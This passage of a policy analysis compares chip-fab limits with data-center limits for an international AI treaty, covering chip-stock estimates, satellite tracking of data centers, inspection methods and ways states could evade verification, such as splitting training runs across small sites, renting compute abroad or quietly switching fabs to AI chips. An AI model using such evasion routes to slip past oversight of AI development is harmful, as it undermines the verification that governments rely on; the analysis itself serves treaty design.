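| After one year | 130 | 29 | 52 | 88 |
| After two years | 154 | 37 | 62 | 110 |
| After three years | 173 | 43 | 69 | 128 |
| Ceiling | 250 | 67 | 100 | 200 |

Waiting one year raises the ceiling from 67 million to between 100 and 200 million. While output grows this fast, the start date matters more than most details of the limit. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate could allow several times as much computing as one that freezes output on the day talks begin.

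The retirement rate is the least certain number in the calculation. The 20% rate is based on an assumed average life of five years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the chips OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for multiple years but does not give a lifespan. With output frozen at the 2025 level, the ceiling would be 40 million if chips lasted three years and 133 million if they lasted ten.

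A freeze on fabs would probably lengthen the lives of AI chips. Owners now replace many chips that still work because new ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. If new chips became scarce, owners would keep the old ones running and repair more of them. This would raise the ceiling on total AI computing without any increase in chip production.

Assuming a constant retirement rate also understates growth in the first few years, because most of today's chips are new. If every chip lasted exactly five years, hardly any would retire at first. With production frozen at its 2025 level, the stock would then reach 58 million after three years, rather than 43 million, and its ceiling of 67 million after four.

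Of the proposed limits, only a verified shutdown of fabs would shrink the stock of AI chips, and only gradually. If 20% of the chips were retired each year, about half would remain after three years, which could still be enough for dangerous training runs.

### How well anyone knows the stock

The estimates for 2025, by You and colleagues, come largely from public accounts. They estimate sales of Nvidia and AMD chips by dividing revenue by likely prices. For Google's chips they start from what its supplier Broadcom earns, and for Amazon's they rely partly on the size of two large data centers. These methods work reasonably well for companies that sell chips or report to shareholders, but would not work for a government that made chips for its own use and published nothing.

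China's output is harder to estimate. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's production at 200,000 AI chips, while You et al. estimate about 800,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. You et al. convert their estimate to 530,000 H100-equivalents (range 450,000 to 620,000). That is about 4% of the 13 million added worldwide, so even a large error would hardly change the world total, but it would matter a great deal to a treaty that gave each country its own ceiling.

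Chips that have been sold may not be running yet, because some are still in warehouses or on trucks. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. A treaty that counted chips sold would therefore include millions more than one that counted only working chips.

### The delay before a cap takes effect

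The table assumes that output freezes on the first day, but a ban on new fabs would not do that. Unless the treaty ordered them to stop, companies would finish the fabs already under construction and fill them with tools. TSMC's projects in Arizona and Tainan, for example, will add output in 2027 and 2028. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to open cleanroom at Yongin fab two months early* reports that SK Hynix has brought forward the second phase of its Yongin site to 2027 and the third to 2028.

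On the schedule TSMC's chief executive gave, a fab started in late 2026 would open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Each wafer spends up to four months in the fab, and its chips then go through packaging and server assembly. Installation adds a little more time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered hardware into use, though by the end of the year this had fallen to weeks.

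If a ban on new fabs were signed at the end of 2026, output could therefore rise until about 2030. If output doubled before leveling off, the ceiling on the stock would double too, from 250 to 500 in the example above.

Companies could make the delay longer on purpose. The cleanroom in Dalian was finished years before its owner tried to equip it, and others could put up similar shells before a treaty's deadline. Shells cost much less than finished fabs, since equipment accounts for most of a fab's price. The treaty could remove this incentive by basing the cut-off on when tools are installed instead of when construction starts, though satellites would then be less useful for checking compliance.

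A ban on shipments of EUV machines would take effect sooner than a limit on fab buildings, because new buildings would have no machines to put in them. Stopping ASML's deliveries at the end of 2026 would leave about 350 machines in use, compared with the 545 that its plans imply for the end of 2028. This difference is the strongest argument for limiting machines instead of buildings.

### What a chip count leaves out

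Scher and colleagues cite algorithmic progress that triples the useful work a chip can do each year. At that rate, the same chips could do 27 times as much after three years, while the frozen output in the example increases the stock by a factor of only 1.7. After three years of a verified shutdown, half of the stock would remain, but it could do about 14 times as much useful work as the whole stock could at the start.

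Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap, because researchers test new algorithms on the same scarce chips. If the yearly gain from better algorithms fell from 3 times to 1.7 times, the chips left after a three-year shutdown could still do 2.5 times as much as the original stock. Nobody has tested how much algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power, and the case for using fab limits alone depends heavily on the answer.

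Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Much of the rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

The leading AI companies could keep growing for some time even if the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20%, and raising that to 80% would quadruple their computing without any new chips. Anthropic, which had the equivalent of little more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, has already agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which contains the equivalent of about 300,000. The agreement did not change any count of fabs, lithography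 machines or chips.

A chip count also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. A developer could pause part of its public service and use those chips for a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five developers use for research, training and running models, but a government would need records from the data centers to establish what particular chips were doing.

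Companies can get around a national limit on chips, but not a worldwide one, by renting computing abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can rent almost as much computing in Southeast Asia, including Thailand and Malaysia, as Chinese-designed chips provide at home. Counting chips by location would miss nearly half of the computing these companies can use.

Until recently, American rules were unclear on remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power, since the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Southeast Asian countries rose up the list of importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China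 tightened. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them.

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a license is now required to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule can also reach chips already installed abroad. A data center needs permission to start renting them to a restricted customer, and data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a license.

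Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how each foreign data center checks who owns or controls its customers. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be awkward for one large training run but practical for serving users. Satellite images of a fab and ASML's accounts would not reveal these rentals.

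The draft treaty on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book would regulate rented computing at the data centers. Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor what those chips did, and the members could ban such rentals if necessary. A fab limit contributes little to this part of the plan.

### The value of slower growth

Supporters of fab limits can accept most of these objections and reply that slowing AI's growth is worthwhile even if nothing stops it. If the stock of AI computing continued to triple every year, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to 540 million in three years. If output were frozen at the 2025 level, the stock would reach about 43 million, less than a tenth as much.

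Tripling for another three years may not be realistic. Epoch AI warns that AI companies' spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and that the current pace cannot continue without major economic changes. If the stock only doubled each year, it would reach 160 million, still almost four times the total under the freeze.

Better algorithms reduce the benefit of a cap but do not cancel it. If chips and algorithms each triple AI's effective computing every year, the total grows ninefold a year. Under a freeze at 2025 output, with algorithms improving as before, three years of that growth would take a little over five. If the stock of chips would otherwise only have doubled each year, three years of growth would take about four. A freeze would therefore delay progress by one to two years over that period, and by more if scarce chips also slowed research on algorithms. A ban on new fabs alone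 would delay it less, since output would keep rising for years.

A delay of one or two years could be enough to test safety methods, pass laws or negotiate a stronger agreement. ChinaTalk's discussion of export controls similarly argues that limiting China's chip production would give the United States more time to deal with increasingly powerful AI. Delay is worth less if the chips already in data centers are enough to build the systems that supporters of a cap fear. In that case, slowing the supply of new chips would come too late, and the limit would have to cover how companies use the chips they have.

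## Fab limits compared with data-center limits

Rules about existing chips have to apply in data centers, where the chips run. A size limit would cap the computing power of a site or a country. A use limit would ban certain work, such as training runs above a set amount of computation. Outsiders can at least try to check a size limit with overhead imagery, as they can with fabs, and researchers have already practiced this on real sites.

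### Watching data centers from above

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares images of two sites with what companies and local authorities had announced. FAS is a Washington research group best known for its counts of nuclear weapons.

Khazna is building a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts. The company announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company had also promised to open the site by the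 third quarter of 2025, and by April it was promising only to finish an "initial phase" by December 2026.

The other site was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation, about 150 megawatts. FAS saw a second substation of similar size and inferred that it had a similar capacity, which the utility's plans confirmed. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, although FAS reports that xAI had permission for only 15. Residents complained, xAI removed some of the turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

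FAS already knew both addresses. It considers images much better for tracking construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one, because even very large data centers can look too generic to recognize.

Epoch AI's map of frontier data centers began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

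The 46% doesn't measure the chance of detecting a hidden site. It understates what a government could do, since the map comes from a small nonprofit that prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But the owners of the mapped sites were hardly hiding them. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases, and then studies it with satellite images and permits. Its researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, for example, from a New York Times article. They then searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

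After finding a site, the researchers estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate can be badly wrong if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. Part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

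Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to check from outside because China publishes less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks it building by building. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, which the researchers could tell from the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. They estimated the campus's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, leaving out one of its three zones because the cooling there was too weak for AI. The images did not show which chips were inside or how full the racks were, so the researchers relied on company statements, the chips Huawei had available and a reported occupancy rate of 76% for the area.

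### The case for following chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI catalogue by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, has an appendix called "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". Its main argument is that a dangerous data center may be too small to find. Developers can split a training run between distant sites, as Google did when it trained its early Gemini models across several data centers. A state that needed 100,000 H100s could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out because the world already had around 500 data centers of more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat would accept a 30% higher cost for splitting the run.

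They add that each year AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, a cluster with the computing power of 5,000 H100s would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

Another argument for fab limits is that "data center" is the wrong category to regulate. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway, so it may be simpler to track the chips from the start, at the fewer than 20 fabs that make them.

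The 80% figure is out of date, since AI sites have grown much faster than the rest of the industry. The argument about small sites has held up better, but splitting a cluster also gives observers more chances to find a site. If they had a 10% chance of finding any one site, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20, and one would be enough to expose the violation. The 88% figure assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be entirely, because a disguise that works at one site will probably work at the next.

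Scher and Thiergart's argument supports monitoring fabs more than limiting them. Their plan needs inspectors to record chips as they leave the fab and then track where they go, which a ban on new fabs or machine shipments doesn't do. Such a ban also doesn't cover chips already sold, and the 100,000 chips in their example are only half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025. They conclude that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centers, and that monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where deception is less of a threat.

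### Is a fab really harder to hide?

Suppose a state wants 100,000 H100s that nobody knows about. If it already has the chips, it needs 120 to 140 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, in one place or many. If it has to make them, a secret fab with one EUV machine could do so in three weeks to six months of full production, depending on which of the two output rates given earlier is used. Such a fab would draw perhaps 20 to 40 megawatts and fit in a large warehouse.

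The fab's building alone is easier to hide than a single large data center, though harder to hide than one 6-megawatt cluster. A fab is hard to hide because of its contents. The state has to obtain an EUV machine that ASML believes is somewhere else, or build its own, and then find dozens of other specialized tools, a supply of photoresist and engineers who can run the process. A data center operator needs transformers, generators and cooling units, which thousands of ordinary businesses also buy.

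Fabs are therefore hardest to hide in a country with no chip industry. They would be easier to hide in China, whose engineers already make 7-nanometer chips with imported DUV machines, and in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where specialized tools and experienced staff would attract little attention.

### The two limits on the same tests

The table compares what outsiders can do without inspectors.

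| Test | Fab limit | Data-center limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | High for a commercial-size fab, low for one with a single EUV machine | Good for a site of 100 megawatts or more if there is a lead on its location, low for one of 6 megawatts |
| Warning time | Three to five years before a new fab reaches full output | One to three and a half years for a large new site, none for a new use of existing chips |
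| False alarms | Memory fabs and fabs with older processes | Ordinary data centers and other large industrial buildings |
| Link to AI capability | Loose, because the share of AI chips is unknown | Closer, because power limits computing |
| Access needed | None to see construction, but inspectors to measure output | None to see construction, but detailed access to learn what the chips are doing |

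Estimates of the warning time for data centers vary with what they measure. FAS gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most sites. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation for the sites on Epoch AI's map. Fabs generally take longer, and their chips must then be packaged and installed. But a state could build the data center while the fab was going up, so the two periods can overlap.

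False alarms are probably easier to resolve at data centers than at fabs. Epoch AI looks for heavy cooling, rows of backup generators and a substation, and few other buildings have all three. A Bitcoin mine also gives off a lot of heat, but it seldom needs many backup generators. At a fab, the visible equipment looks much the same whether the process is new or old. There are far more data centers than fabs, though, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms in total.

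Power is a useful but inexact measure of a data center's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists OpenAI's Abilene site at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, or about 1,240 per megawatt. The figure is 790 for Amazon's New Carlisle site and 480 for Horinger. Abilene's figure is 2.6 times Horinger's, largely because the two sites use different chips. That gap is still much smaller than the 13-fold range in the estimate of how many H100s one EUV machine can support, even though that estimate assumed the machine was used only for AI chips.

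A data-center limit also applies closer to the danger, because a large AI data center can train a model as soon as it opens, whereas a new fab may never make an AI chip. Data centers are therefore better evidence of what a state can do now, and fabs are better evidence of what it could do in several years.

Limits on how data centers are used need the most intrusive access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for hidden data centers from checks on what declared ones do. It describes six ways to verify large-scale AI work. One relies on security features in the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or power use. A determined state could probably get around all three until researchers solve several technical problems. The other three rely on national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.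 They could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement to these methods.

Data centers are numerous, but their ownership is concentrated, like that of fabs, so negotiators would have few owners to deal with. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing it tracked at the end of 2025. All five companies are American, so this concentration helps China check the United States more than it helps the United States check China.

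### Three ways to break a limit

#### A secret new site

Fab limits and data-center limits each directly cover only their own kind of site, but a state with a large secret fab would also need somewhere to run its chips. At the lower of the two output rates, five hidden EUV machines would make about a million H100s a year. Running those chips would take roughly 1,450 megawatts, nearly 14 times as much as the fab itself. The state could spread the chips over hundreds of small sites, which would require more people to keep the secret, or leave most of them in storage, which would give it less computing power. Observers who missed the fab might therefore still notice the data centers.

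Nuclear history suggests that the first clue to a secret facility would come from a person or an intercepted message. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has investigated sites in four countries that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA began such an investigation mainly through its own routine work. A fab offers more opportunities for tips than a small data center because it needs more suppliers and skilled workers.

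#### An undeclared change of use

Neither kind of limit works well when a known site changes what it does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's 2026 capacity in chips of the 7-nanometer generation and newer. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's AI processors use at most 20,000 of those. If SMIC moved the remaining 40,000 to AI, it could triple its output of AI processors without a new building or machine, and satellites would not show the change. SMIC would have to give up its advanced phone chips, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit how many of the processors became finished accelerators.

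At a data center, the equivalent is switching from answering users' questions to a prohibited training run. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity, so a switch to nonstop training could raise consumption by a quarter or more. An electricity meter might record the rise, but satellite images probably wouldn't show it, because analysts can count cooling fans in them but can't measure the fans' speed. Scher and Thiergart think that even with a meter, it would be hard to tell from power use what the data center was computing if a state was trying to disguise it.

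The fab limit still leaves more time to detect a violation in this scenario. Wafers that SMIC switched to AI would spend months in the fab before any chips came out, and customers might notice a shortage of phone processors, whereas the training run could start the same day.

#### Open breakout

In an open breakout, a state announces that it is leaving the treaty, so detection no longer matters. The time other states have to respond depends on what it already owns. Under a ban on new fabs, it would need years to add leading-edge capacity, but it could immediately use its existing chips and switch its fabs to making AI chips. If the treaty had shut its fabs but left the tools in place, it could resume production much sooner than it could build new fabs.

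A fab limit is a better safeguard against states that have few AI chips than against states that already have many. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that the United States has at least 30 times as much AI computing power as China. If China broke out of an agreement, it would need new chips to approach American levels, so a limit on its fabs would delay it significantly. If the United States broke out, it could run very large training projects on the chips it already had. China would therefore get much less warning from the same fab limit than the United States would, and has more reason to insist on limits at data centers.

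A size limit on data centers helps only if a state has fewer working chips than it wants. A state with spare chips in storage must build somewhere to run them, which takes a year or more unless it has empty halls ready. Epoch AI assumes it takes only three months to fill a completed building at Horinger with servers, so a treaty would have to count empty halls as capacity.

### What inspectors would add at fabs

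Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to calculate the most chips it could make. If inspectors found six EUV machines in a building the size of one in Tainan, the machines would support 21,000 wafer starts a month at the middle rate used earlier. At their rated speed, and with fewer exposures per wafer, they could support about 90,000. The building has room for only about 28,000 wafer starts a month, so floor area sets the upper limit in this example.

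At 50 good chips per wafer, 28,000 wafers a month would yield 1.4 million H100-sized processors. The true number could be anywhere from zero to that figure. This kind of inspection is useful for a treaty that limits capacity, but it cannot enforce a quota on AI chips.

Baker describes a stricter system, meant to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work at fabs, not as a recommendation. States would declare every machine that makes advanced AI chips, along with its location and a unique identifier. Inspectors would then check for several kinds of cheating:

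- To catch a fab that underreports its output, they would attach instruments to the machines or their power supply, and compare the readings with the materials the fab buys.
- To find an undeclared machine inside a declared fab, they would search the building and compare it with its plans, in case there was a hidden room.
- To catch secret deliveries, they would keep a permanent watch on the gates for chips going out and machine parts coming in. This is called portal monitoring.

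American inspectors used portal monitoring at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Chips are much smaller than missiles, but a fab that ships 28,000 wafers a month in the usual boxes of 25 fills only about 37 boxes a day, so inspectors could count them all. They could then compare the total with the exposures recorded on the lithography machines. The fab would have to explain any large discrepancy with scrapped wafers, which it could be required to keep.

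Counting boxes does not show what the wafers contain. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine samples, possibly partway through production. Even a quick look could help, because a wafer holds only about 60 of the largest AI processors but several hundred phone chips. A manufacturer could respond by designing AI processors as groups of smaller dies, so inspectors would eventually need to see the designs or test the chips, which fab owners would resist more than a count of machines.

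Without inspectors, the treaty would have to rely on the parts of each limit that outsiders can check.

| Limit | What outsiders can check | What inspectors would add |
|---|---|---|
| No new fabs | Construction of commercial-size fabs | Whether a suspicious building is a leading-edge fab, and whether an old fab has been converted |
| Ceiling on EUV machines | A rough world total | The serial number and location of each machine |
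| Ceiling on wafer starts | Very little | Counts of exposures, wafers and boxes |
| Ban on EUV shipments | ASML's reported sales and deliveries | A search for smuggled parts and domestic machines |
| Verified shutdown | Closure of an entire site | Whether part of a site is still processing wafers |

A ban on new fabs, a ban on EUV shipments and the closure of entire sites therefore remain largely checkable from outside. A worldwide ceiling on EUV machines is a borderline case, while per-country ceilings and wafer quotas need inspectors. If a treaty also covers DUV machines, outsiders can check much less.

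### Using both limits

Inspectors can use chip counts to check one limit against the other. If they know the number of chips that existed at the start, the number made since and the number destroyed, they can calculate how many should be in declared data centers. Finding fewer would point to hidden sites, even if no satellite had found them, and finding more would point to hidden production.

Epoch AI's 46% comes from a crude public version of this calculation, which compares the computing power on Epoch's map with Epoch's own estimate of AI chip sales. Without the sales estimate, nobody would know how much the map was missing. The confidence interval, 30% to 79%, is far too wide for a treaty. An error of half a percent in a stock of 20 million H100s would be enough to hide the 100,000 in Scher and Thiergart's example. Inspectors would therefore need serial numbers, recorded when chips leave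 the packaging plant and checked again at the data center.

They would also need a census of existing chips, which is the weakest part of the plan. A state could remove some chips from its records before the census, and no later count at the fabs would reveal them. Sales records would help account for Nvidia's chips, but would help less with chips that Google or Huawei made for their own use.

Fab limits would make the rest of this work easier, because fewer new chips would enter the register each year and an owner who moved chips to a secret site would find them harder to replace. Size limits on data centers would reduce the value of secret chip production, because a state could not openly install the extra chips. Both limits would help in these ways even if detection were imperfect.

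The parties could introduce the limits in stages, starting with satellite monitoring of large new data centers and a ban on EUV shipments, since neither needs inspectors. Inspections at fabs and packaging plants could follow, and then access to the data centers. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The early stages would leave changes in how fabs and data centers are used almost unchecked, but they would slow the growth in computing power while negotiators worked on the later ones.

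Even the full combination would give little warning of an open breakout by a state with millions of chips on its own territory. Inspectors could report their expulsion, but the state could start training the same day. To gain more time, the parties would have to destroy some of the chips or move them to countries the state does not control.
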